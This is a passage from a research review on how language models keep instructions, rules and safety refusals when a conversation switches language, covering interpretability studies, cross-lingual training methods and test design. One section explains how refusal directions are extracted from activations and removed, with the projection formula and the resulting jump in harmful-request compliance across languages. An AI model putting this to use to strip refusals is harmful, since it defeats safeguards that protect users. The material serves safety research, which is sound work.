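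Results on maths problems give some further support for the separation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested prompts that kept the problem in its original language but gave the worked examples in English or Chinese. With an explicit instruction, accuracy on these prompts was 74.6%, compared with 70.8% when everything was in the problem's language. The share of answers in the requested language was also higher (97.0% against 94.5%).

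### Language information in every layer

The middle layers still represent which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, took 400,000 sentences that exist in Spanish, Portuguese and French and averaged Llama 3.2 1B's activations for each sentence. In layer 8 of 16, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. If that layer represented only meaning, the three versions of a sentence would have similar activations there.

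This counts against a strict version of the three-stage account, in which language disappears in the middle and returns at the end, but it doesn't rule out shared concepts. An activation in this model has 2,048 numbers, which leaves room for both a concept and the language it came from. Martins and Dunn show that the language is easy to recover, and patching shows that later layers can still use the concept.

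Individual features are also a mix of language-specific and shared ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mainly in the early to middle layers.

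Harrasse and colleagues, by contrast, found that early layers were mostly language-specific. The results may differ because the studies selected features differently. Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that were active on more than 10% of a language's tokens. Many of the early features in Harrasse and colleagues' study responded to single tokens, and a feature for one Spanish word would be active too rarely to pass that filter.

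How much two languages share inside a model also depends on the model and the languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found almost no sharing between English and Mandarin in GPT-2, an old model that learned mostly from English, but more in Llama and Qwen. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found shared grammar mechanisms across fifteen languages that transferred better between languages with similar structure. A rule given in Spanish might therefore carry over more easily to Portuguese than to Korean, although neither study tested such rules.

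### Mixed questions lean towards one language

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, found that a model's representation of a question that mixes two languages usually leans towards one of them rather than falling halfway between. They compared four versions of the same factual question: one all in English, one all in another language such as Korean, one with English grammar and some Korean words, and one with Korean grammar and some English words.

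The paper's measure, anchor bias, compares the model's activations for the mixed question with its activations for the English version and the version in the other language. It is the similarity to the English version minus the similarity to the other version, so a positive number means the mixed question is closer to English. The table gives averages for ten models. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

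| Version of the question | Anchor bias | Answer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All English | – | 14.8 |
| English grammar, some foreign words | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Foreign grammar, some English words | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| All foreign | – | 6.7 |

Questions with foreign grammar also contain more foreign words, but when Park and colleagues compared questions with similar proportions of each language in two of the models, the gap in anchor bias remained. When they kept the words but changed their order, they found that the words determine which language the question leans towards, while the grammar affects how far it leans. The pattern also appeared when Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese replaced English, so it isn't just a pull towards English.

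Anchoring is compatible with a shared middle stage. Park and colleagues averaged their measure over the upper half of the layers, and the lean towards the foreign language was strongest in the last 30%, where, according to the three-stage account, the model should be preparing words in a particular language.

The researchers also tried to correct the lean with a method called CANVAS. In the last 30% of layers, it replaces the activation h of each foreign word with (1 − α)h + αc, where c is the average activation of the English words in the same question. The strength α is greater when the question leans further towards the foreign language. CANVAS raised the average score of all 13 models tested, usually by about one point or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, it raised the score from 15.8 to 17.5, while the same kind of change in a random direction raised it to 16.1.

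CANVAS also helped somewhat with conversations in which several people mixed languages. In the two sets that mixed English with either Indonesian or Hausa, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 2.6 points. These questions tested whether a model understood the conversation, not whether it would obey a Spanish instruction when answering in English.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

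Refusals have given researchers a more direct way to study behaviour across languages, because a fairly simple change to the activations can switch them on or off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a refusal direction in each language as follows:

1. They gave the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. They used only harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse.
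2. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a candidate direction, r.
3. They repeated this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the candidate whose removal reduced refusals most without greatly changing the model's other behaviour.

To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

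x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They could also encourage refusals by adding a multiple of r to x.

Wang and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from English and removed it while models answered harmful requests in 14 languages. The models complied far more often in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, raising compliance to near or above 90% in every language where the models had previously refused reliably. Wang and colleagues call these languages safety-aligned and conclude that the refusal direction is universal among them.

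Yoruba was the exception. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the study, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other low-resource languages.

In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Each row of the table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model didn't refuse after she removed a direction taken from one language.

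| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction works in every language tested. The model already refused few Bashkir and Tajik requests, but removing the English direction eliminated more than 80% of those refusals. The Bashkir and Tajik directions don't work even in their own languages. Removing the Tajik direction left Tajik replies unchanged, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often.

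Ivanova concludes that these two directions don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That is a little too strong for the Tajik direction, since removing it raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. It seems to be a poor estimate of the refusal direction that still captures part of it.

We should expect a poor estimate of the direction if the model rarely refuses in the language used to find it. The layer may also matter. The English direction came from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. The experiment used one model and machine-translated requests, so it can't rule out a usable Bashkir direction.

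Adding the English direction only partly solved the problem. It lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, but from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The refusal mechanism is evidently available for requests in Bashkir, but those requests seldom activate it on their own.

### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because nothing in its activations marks the request as harmful, or because the mark is there but doesn't lead to a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba.

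They took a direction from ten high-resource languages and defined each request's harmfulness score as how far its activation lay along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These included some languages in which the model usually failed to refuse harmful requests.

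However, harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. In an invented example, a model refuses any request that scores above 10. Harmful requests score about 15 in English and 8 in Amharic, while harmless ones score about 3 in both. The score would still separate harmful from harmless requests in Amharic, but the model would answer both kinds.

If that is the problem, raising the scores should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues found that it often did, and that lower-resource languages needed a larger increase. They built a small classifier to select which requests get the increase, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

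Many failures remained, for different reasons in different models. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. In 68% of Qwen's failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the request and the software had added the direction, but the model answered anyway.

The title somewhat overstates the evidence that the model recognizes harmful requests. The harmless requests in the original dataset were ordinary instructions, so the classifiers might partly be detecting alarming subjects or vocabulary rather than a judgement that the request is harmful. They did also work on two other safety datasets, but much better for Gemma than for Llama. Researchers can detect harmfulness from the activations, but that doesn't prove that the model's later layers can detect it in Amharic.

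Still, the experiment illustrates how a model can represent a concept similarly in two languages without applying the rule that depends on it in both. The failed edits in the previous section may be another example, since English and Chinese questions about Britain's government presumably involve many of the same concepts. *Who Bridges Safety?* tries to strengthen the transfer of safety behaviour between languages by training the parts of a model that carry it.

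The same could happen with the four-word limit. The model might correctly represent the limit given in Spanish and still write a long English answer, because the limit has too little influence on the reply. In that case, better Spanish comprehension wouldn't help much.

### Has anyone traced an instruction across a language switch?

No published study appears to have traced an instruction from a message in one language to a reply in another. The closest is *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), which examined how three models follow a rule supplied in the prompt: if a number is greater than 5, write "dog", otherwise write "cat". The study used versions of the rule in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala.

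To separate the test (is the number greater than 5?) from the answer word, the researchers also ran the model with the two answers swapped, so that a number above 5 led to "cat". They then pasted the last token's activation from the swapped run into the normal one. The output should stay "dog" if a layer carries only the result of the test, because the number is above 5 in both runs, and change to "cat" if the layer carries the answer word.

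For Gemma 3 4B in English, the output followed the test result up to layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23. All three models had a similar band of middle layers that carried the test result, at about the same depth in every language. This finding met the researchers' criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

The model may represent the test differently in each language, even though the test appears at the same depth. Thavarasa and Sukumar didn't try pasting a test result from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another, such as from Tamil into English. They learned a direction in English that swapped "dog" and "cat", and it worked at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese. But it failed for another pair of words, "fox" and "owl". Since the prompts used the English words "dog" and "cat" in every language, the direction probably has more to do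 with those words than with the rule.

Each prompt also gave its rule and its eight worked examples in one language, so the language never switched. The models may have learned the rule partly from the examples.

Two other studies do change language within or between tasks, but they use examples instead of instructions. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted an activation pattern from models translating from English into one language. Adding that pattern also made correct translations into other languages more likely, so a model can represent the task of translating partly independently of the target language.

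Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models worked examples in English and then a question in another language, which resembles a language switch within a single prompt. Shifting the activations by the average difference between the two languages improved the answers across three tasks and 19 languages without any training, so the models had apparently made less use of the English examples than they could have.

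To test the four-word limit with patching, researchers could set up two conversations that are identical except that the Spanish message allows four words in one and twelve in the other, then ask the same question in English in both. They would copy the activations at the words stating the limit from one conversation into the other, one layer at a time, and see which layers change the length of the English reply. Repeating this with activations from an English version of the limit would show whether the model represents the limit interchangeably in the two languages. Outside researchers could run the experiment on open-weight models, but only the developers have the access to activations needed to run it on GPT-5 or Claude.

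## Can training make a model keep its commitments in every language?

Training should make a model obey a given commitment equally often in the same situation, whatever languages the conversation uses. It should also make the model obey often, because a model that ignored the four-word limit in every language would be perfectly consistent.

The wording of a reply may differ between languages, and so may content that depends on place. If an operator tells an assistant to give the local emergency number, the right answer is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. People speak Spanish in both countries, so the assistant has to go by the user's location, not their language.

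No published training method appears to directly target keeping commitments across languages. The closest methods train models to give the same answers to factual questions in different languages, or to refuse harmful requests in more languages.

### Training a model to agree with itself

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency by comparing a model's direct answers with its round-trip answers. In a round trip, an English question is translated into Spanish, the model answers in Spanish, and the answer is translated back into English. The model is consistent if its round-trip answers have nearly the same probabilities as its direct answers to the English question, and if the same holds starting from Spanish.

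The definition lets a model be more confident in one language than in the other. Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the German equivalent, so requiring equal probabilities would be too strict.

The researchers first write down what training should minimise, an objective they call penalized consistency optimization. For an English prompt it is:

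KL(π ‖ ρ) − β₁ × average of log ρ(y₂ | x₂)

- x₁ is the English prompt and x₂ is its Spanish translation.
- y₁ is an English response and y₂ is its Spanish translation.
- ρ is the original model, and ρ(y₂ | x₂) is the probability that it answers x₂ with y₂.
- π is the model in training. The average runs over the responses that π gives to x₁.
- KL(π ‖ ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's responses to x₁ have moved from ρ's.
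- β₁ sets how strongly Spanish influences English. A second number, β₂, does the same in the other direction.

The first term keeps the model close to the original model. The second rewards English responses whose Spanish translations were likely under the original model. This form assumes that every text has exactly one translation, and that translating it back gives the same text.

Minimising the objective directly is slow, because the model has to generate new responses at every step. But the objective equals the divergence between π and a fixed target, minus a constant, so it is smallest when π matches the target:

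π*(y₁ | x₁) ∝ ρ(y₁ | x₁) × ρ(y₂ | x₂)^β₁

Direct consistency optimization (DCO) therefore fits the model to this target, using prompts and candidate responses that exist in both languages:

loss = Σ | z(y₁ | x₁) − log ρ(y₁ | x₁) − β₁ log ρ(y₂ | x₂) |

Here z is the score that the model being trained gives a response before it converts scores into probabilities, and the sum runs over the responses. The loss for Spanish prompts is the same with the languages swapped. This training doesn't require labels showing which response is correct.

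Suppose a model can give only two replies, one that keeps to the four-word limit and one that breaks it. It keeps the limit 40% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Spanish. With both strengths set to 1, keeping the limit scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and breaking it scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each score by their sum gives a 73% chance of keeping the limit in both languages, up from 40% in English and down from 80% in Spanish.

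Liu and colleagues tested nine models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, which together cover 26 languages. They scored consistency by comparing how a model ranked the same candidate answers in two languages. Training on twelve languages at once raised the consistency of the five models in the main comparison by 2.7 to 10.6 points on general-knowledge questions. Accuracy also rose, by 0.4 to 7.5 points in English and by an average of 0.5 to 9.6 points in the other languages. Training one model on 390 microeconomics questions raised its consistency in other subjects by about 11 points.

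Training can raise accuracy without correct answers to learn from because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy of the answer probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.98 for questions it got wrong and 0.41 for those it got right. So when a model's answers in two languages disagree, the right answer usually outweighs the wrong one.

### When agreement spreads a mistake

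The same multiplication favours a confident mistake over a hesitant correct answer. The table extends the invented example to a model that usually breaks the limit in Swahili. The percentages show how often the model keeps the limit.

| Other language | β for English | β for the other language | English before → after | Other language before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 1 | 1 | 40% → 73% | 80% → 73% |
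| Swahili | 1 | 1 | 60% → 14% | 10% → 14% |
| Swahili | 0.1 | 10 | 60% → 55% | 10% → 87% |

In the second row, the two languages agree perfectly, but English compliance has collapsed. In the third row, Swahili has very little influence on English, which protects English compliance. The model now prefers the compliant reply in both languages, so it meets the formal definition of consistency, which allows for differences in confidence. But it still keeps the limit much more often in Swahili than in English, so it doesn't meet the aim of equal compliance.

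Liu and colleagues saw a similar result when they paired English with Swahili and Yoruba, the two languages in which accuracy was lowest. The last two columns give changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Pair and weighting | Consistency before → after | English | Other language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili, equal | 49.4 → 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili, English protected | 49.4 → 56.6 | slight rise | +4.2 |
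| Yoruba, equal | 45.7 → 57.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| Yoruba, English protected | 45.7 → 51.7 | +3.0 | +1.4 |

With equal weights, the model became far more consistent between English and Yoruba but got worse in both. Protecting English avoided this but improved consistency less. Liu and colleagues recommend prioritizing whichever language the model handles best, which need not be English. To apply this to commitments, a developer would first have to measure how often the model keeps them in each language.

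We don't know whether a model is also less certain when it is about to break a rule. If it has overlooked a four-word limit, it may write a long answer with high confidence, and DCO could then spread the violation.

The experiments also differ greatly from conversations. Most used multiple-choice questions or one-word facts, each in a single prompt. The one test of longer answers covered only English and Chinese and used reinforcement learning on the original objective instead of DCO. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese.

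Free replies are harder because a reply that meets a word limit in English may exceed it when translated into Spanish. Training that rewards matching translations could therefore teach a model to break the limit. It would be safer to compare whether the replies comply than whether they match. Liu and colleagues also warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

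### Strengthening the pathways that refusals share

A developer could instead train only the parts of a model that already produce the desired behaviour in several languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* does this for refusals, using English and nine other languages:

1. For each language, the researchers find the neurons that contribute most to refusing 802 harmful requests. They discard those that are also important for answering 1,000 ordinary ones.
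2. They link neurons in neighbouring layers into pathways. Two neurons are linked if they are active together more reliably on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if changing the first affects the second much more than changing a random neuron does.
3. They identify the links that English has in common with each other language.
4. They fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with safe replies, in English and in translation. They change only the parameters on the English pathways, which include the shared links. These make up 0.46% to 0.71% of the model.

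To test whether the shared pathways matter, the researchers replaced their activity with its average level on ordinary requests. This raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful replies in the other languages from 32.5% to 91.7% on one benchmark. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways barely changed the rate, which was 32.3%.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful replies on MultiJail, averaged over languages, after training different parts of each model. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters.

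| Parameters trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Random pathways, same number | 9.6 | 26.9 | 9.0 |
| All parameters | 8.7 | 24.5 | 8.9 |
| LoRA | 2.5 | 24.9 | 5.9 |
| Safety pathways | 2.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Choosing the right pathways made a large difference for Qwen. For Llama, random pathways gave about 85% of the same improvement, so most of the benefit came from the training data. LoRA did as well as the safety pathways on Gemma and, in the study's other benchmark, slightly better on Llama. Qwen's result is also uncertain, because another comparison in the same study lists its rate before training as 15.2% instead of 28.1%. The rate after training is 8.3% in both.

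The gains were large in some lower-resource languages. Llama's harmful replies fell from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali. The gains also extended to languages left out of training. In five tests with Gemma, each on a language omitted from that test's training data, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

Two other studies had similar results. *One Anchor for All* (2026) trained only shared neurons in models that also process images, and found that safety training in English alone carried over to other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four languages and reports safer behaviour in six others as well, including Swahili and Javanese.

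It is unclear whether the approach would work for a user's instructions. Researchers can look for refusal in advance because it is the same behaviour in response to many requests, whereas an instruction such as a four-word limit exists only in one conversation. The closest equivalent to refusal would be a general pathway for applying earlier instructions, which nobody appears to have identified across languages.

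### What translated training data leaves out

*Who Bridges Safety?* made its non-English training data by translating English requests. Translated requests usually still mention the people, groups and events that an English speaker would. A rule against promoting extremist groups applies to different groups in different countries, so a model needs local knowledge to apply it equally well everywhere.

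Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replace the harmful words in an English request with labelled gaps, translate the rest, and fill the gaps with words in the new language. Some versions contain local references, and others contain harmless words so that the model also learns which similar-looking requests to answer. The resulting training set has more than a million prompts in 44 languages. They report that training on it made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

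The benefit of local references is less clear. On average, seven of the eight models tested gave fewer harmful replies to the localized requests than to plain translations, although the localized requests exposed some additional failures. The harmless versions are also imperfect, since native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

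The paired design would also suit commitments, because a model trained only on conversations in which an old rule still applies may learn to apply every old rule forever.

### A separate safeguard trained on little data

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train a second model to check for harmful content. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one with 3 billion parameters using only 1,000 English examples. A much larger model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the reasoning for each example, and the small model learned to imitate that reasoning. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct judgements and reasoning that was neither too long nor repetitive.

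The last stage was meant to reduce differences between languages. The researchers translated the examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi. When the model judged an example wrongly in one language and correctly in another, they trained it to prefer the correct reasoning. A penalty discouraged changes to the judgement that was already correct.

The finished safeguard performed about as well as a model of the same size trained on 127,600 examples, except in Hindi on one of the two published benchmarks, where it was clearly worse. But the cross-language stage raised the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100, by only about 0.3 points across six languages and both benchmarks. On one benchmark, the gap between English and Bengali grew from 6.3 to 6.8 points because English improved more.

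The penalty did prevent some damage. Without it, the same kind of training lowered the Chinese scores by 5 to 8 points.

A similar checker could compare each reply with an operator's rules and flag violations in any language. It would have to handle rules in one language and a reply in another, which this safeguard was not trained to do.

### Teaching a model to use earlier messages

The methods so far train on single requests, which may not teach a model to remember a rule. *DIAL* (2026) tested this with instructions to include a certain concept in every reply. In one experiment, it fine-tuned a model on requests, half of which followed one to four earlier exchanges. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the model still stopped including the concept from the second message onwards. By the tenth message it scored 0.12, no better than a model without steering (0.16).

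The likely reason is that the earlier exchanges were unrelated to the request, so training never required the model to use them. *TurnWise* (2026) has a similar limitation for this purpose. It builds conversations of two to eight user messages by placing paraphrases or related questions before an existing request. It generates those messages independently of one another, so the final request isn't designed to depend on a rule from the first message.

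Training can help models use earlier messages when a task requires them. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on tasks whose details arrive over several messages. Before this training, the models did at least 31% worse on these tasks than when they received all the details at once. Training closed 75% to 100% of that gap, but the smallest model got somewhat worse at single-message tasks.

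The closest existing data for commitments comes from *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on a family of Arabic-centred models. Its developers generated 8,063 English and Arabic conversations in which the last request depends on an earlier instruction, fact, document version or statement by the assistant. Automated checks confirmed that at least one exchange separated the earlier information from the last request, and that the last message didn't repeat that information. The strictest check confirmed that changing the earlier information would change the correct answer. Two models from different developers had to approve each conversation.

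Each of these conversations is set in English, Modern Standard Arabic or an Arabic dialect, and the design doesn't require switching between them. Other work mixes languages but doesn't test whether commitments last. Oh and colleagues trained a model to choose the reply language for mixed-language requests, but each request was a single message. *PingPong* (2026) has long conversations that mix languages, but it uses them to test question answering, summarising and topic classification. No published training set appears to include conversations in which a commitment must still hold after the language changes.

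### A proposal for switched training conversations

What follows is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. Developers could start with conversations like those in *Jais 3* and write several versions of each. For the four-word limit, set in Spanish before the user switches to English, these might be:

| Version | What happens | Correct reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule stands | The user asks about another theory | English, at most four words |
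| A different rule | The Spanish message had asked for at least thirty words | English, at least thirty words |
| The rule ends | The user says that longer answers are now fine | English, normal length |
| A change is dropped | The user suggests longer answers, then decides against them | English, at most four words |
| A rule about language | The user had also asked for answers only in Spanish | Spanish, at most four words |

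The fourth version matters because models handle rejected changes worse than accepted ones. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* also found a 4.4-point drop in accuracy from discussion that changed nothing, so some conversations should include harmless clarifications.

Each version should exist entirely in Spanish, entirely in English, and with a switch in each direction. Otherwise, the model might learn that a change of language signals that an old rule is about to matter. Some conversations should switch repeatedly, use more than two languages, or move into a low-resource language, as Bush and colleagues recommend for tests.

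Real chat logs may contain too few examples of language switching if they come mainly from heavy users. Bush and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with AI switched languages less, possibly because they had learned that English gets better results.

Developers could train on these conversations by pairing a reply that keeps the commitment with one that breaks it. Both replies should be in the correct language, so that the model learns to keep the commitment rather than to prefer a language. Keeping commitments and replying in the correct language can conflict. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that forcing a small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe.

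Another option is DCO, which Liu and colleagues suggest extending from translations to paraphrases. A developer could similarly pair a conversation that switches language with its single-language version. But this would help only where the model behaves reliably in the single-language version. In the language-switching experiment, models often failed without any switch, so training them to match that behaviour would preserve most of their failures.

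Researchers could test whether including language switches in the training data helps by training two copies of a model on the same number of conversations, one with switches and one without. If both copies improved equally on conversations that change language, developers could use ordinary multi-turn data, which is easier to produce and check.

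## How should a test of commitments across languages be built?

To find out whether a change of language makes a model less likely to keep a commitment, testers need versions of each conversation that differ only in language. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova had such versions, but they switched languages only once, always at the last message, and pooled results for instructions and remembered facts. The proposed design below extends theirs with features of other tests, but nobody has run it as a whole.

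### What to vary

The test should vary four things:

- the language of the commitment
- the language of the later request that puts it to use
- the number of messages between them
- the kind of commitment: an operator's rule, a user's instruction, a correction or a promise by the assistant

Trained refusals need a separate set of conversations because they aren't stated in any message. In these conversations, testers would change the language of the ordinary chat that comes before a harmful request.

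The messages in between also have a language. With Spanish and English, that makes eight patterns. The table lists the four that begin in Spanish, and swapping the two languages gives the other four.

| Commitment | Messages in between | Later request | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | No switch (baseline) |
| Spanish | Spanish | English | A switch just before the request |
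| Spanish | English | English | A switch just after the commitment |
| Spanish | English | Spanish | A switch and a return |

The test should include switches back to the earlier language because real users make them. The students whom Bush and colleagues observed went back and forth between English and the Creole. Messages that mix languages were rare in those chats, so they can wait for a later test.

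Testing a rule at a few widely spaced distances, such as 2, 12 and 50 turns, would be more informative than testing it at many close together, because success rates changed little with distance in an English benchmark. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) describes this benchmark, which states one lasting rule, continues with related requests, and then checks whether the model still applies the rule. The average success rate of seven models was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a longer test of six models, the rate was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each figure in the longer test comes from 72 replies, so the drop after turn 30 is a difference of only four replies.

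Zhu and Yuan also wrote their follow-up requests to share almost no words with the rule. This precaution matters even more across languages. If an English rule and a later English message both mention "bullet points", the repeated phrase serves as a reminder. The same message might not serve as one if the rule were in Spanish, so the switch would look more harmful than it is.

With 200 conversations for each of the four kinds of commitment, eight patterns and three distances, a model would have to write 19,200 replies for one pair of languages. A smaller first round could use one distance and four patterns (the two baselines and the two late switches), which needs 3,200 replies. The replies saved would be better used to test a second pair that includes a low-resource language, such as English and Swahili, than to add more conversations in Spanish.

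### Two scores for every reply

Each reply should get one score for keeping the commitment and another for being in the expected language. Testers can then also report how often a reply passes both. The maths experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* show why one score isn't enough. When the prompts had English worked examples, changing only the cue for the answer moved accuracy by −0.4 to +2.4 points but lowered the share of replies in the problem's language by 4 to 49 points.

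Testers have to decide the expected language separately for each conversation. It is usually the language of the latest message, unless the user has said "answer only in Spanish". The two scores measure the same thing for that instruction, so testers should report conversations that contain it separately.

### Calculating the switch effect

Let SE be a model's score on one conversation when the commitment is in Spanish and the later request is in English: 1 if the reply keeps the commitment and 0 if it doesn't. ES is the score for the opposite direction, and EE and SS are the scores for the versions entirely in English and entirely in Spanish. For late switches, the switch effect for that conversation is:

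switch effect = ½ × [(SE − EE) + (ES − SS)]

Averaging this over all conversations gives the overall effect. Each pair of inner brackets compares two versions that end with the same request in the same language, and a general weakness in Spanish cancels out, as in the earlier calculation. The two differences are also worth publishing separately, because a model may do worse in only one direction.

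Suppose that testers run 100 conversations in one direction and get these results:

| | Keeps the commitment after a switch | Breaks it after a switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it without a switch | 68 | 12 |
| Breaks it without a switch | 4 | 16 |

Compliance is 80% without a switch and 72% with one, so the effect is −8 points. Only 16 conversations had different results in the two versions. In 12 of them the model complied only without the switch, and in 4 only with it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only these conversations. If switching made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, would then be 0.077, which is the exact sign test's p-value and falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold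 for significance.

If the proportions were the same in 400 conversations, the split would be 48 to 16 and the p-value about 0.00008. The estimate would still be −8 points, but the approximate 95% confidence interval would run from −12 to −4 instead of from −16 to 0.

The smaller result is so close to the threshold that the choice of test decides whether it counts as significant. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a variant called mid-p for small samples of yes-or-no results. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which here lowers the p-value to 0.049. Testers should therefore choose the test before they see the data, and nobody should treat 0.049 and 0.077 as different findings.

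Testers can also work out the sample size in advance. Let D be the share of conversations whose result changes and d the size of the effect. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 0.05 level is:

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d²

With D = 0.16 and d = 0.08, as in the example, n is about 194. For an effect of 3 points with the same D, n is about 1,400. The average effects calculated earlier from the language-switching experiment ranged from 0 to −5 points, so 182 conversations were probably too few to measure most of them.

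Random variation makes D larger, and GPT-5's results in that experiment varied a good deal between identical runs. Running each version several times and averaging the scores would reduce this noise. The repeated runs must still count as one conversation, because running 100 conversations three times gives less information than running 300 different conversations.

The total can also hide changes that cancel out. If 12 conversations got worse and 12 got better, the net effect would be zero even though the switch might have mattered in many of them. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* describes this problem in its comparison of transcripts with audio, where a model could have almost the same average in both but meet different requirements in each. Testers should publish all four numbers in the table and repeat the runs to see which changes persist.

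### Lessons from switching models mid-conversation

A service may also change the model in the middle of a conversation, for example when its usual model is unavailable. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect with a paired design that also suits tests of language changes. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and another wrote the last one. From the resulting score, they subtracted the second model's score on the same conversation when it had written every reply itself.

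They tested all 81 ordered pairs of nine models, including each model paired with itself, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark, Multi-IF, adds new rules over three turns and uses software to check whether the final reply satisfies all of them. Switching models changed success rates on Multi-IF by between −8 and +13 points. The largest gain came when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the early replies and GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, finished the conversation.

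A test across languages can reuse the full grid of ordered pairs, because switching from one model to another often had a different effect from switching in the opposite direction. It can also reuse the paired bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. The software draws conversations at random with replacement, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this 1,000 times to measure how much the average varies. Unlike the sign test, the bootstrap also works for the average of two directions or several runs.

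The third is a way to summarise the grid. Khraishi and colleagues modelled each effect as a constant plus one number for the model that wrote the history and one for the model that finished the conversation. This predicted about 70% of the variation in effects between pairs on one benchmark and 74% on the other. A test across languages would use one number for the language of the history and one for the language of the request. Nobody has checked whether the same pattern holds for languages, but if it does, testers could estimate the effect for pairs they hadn't tried.

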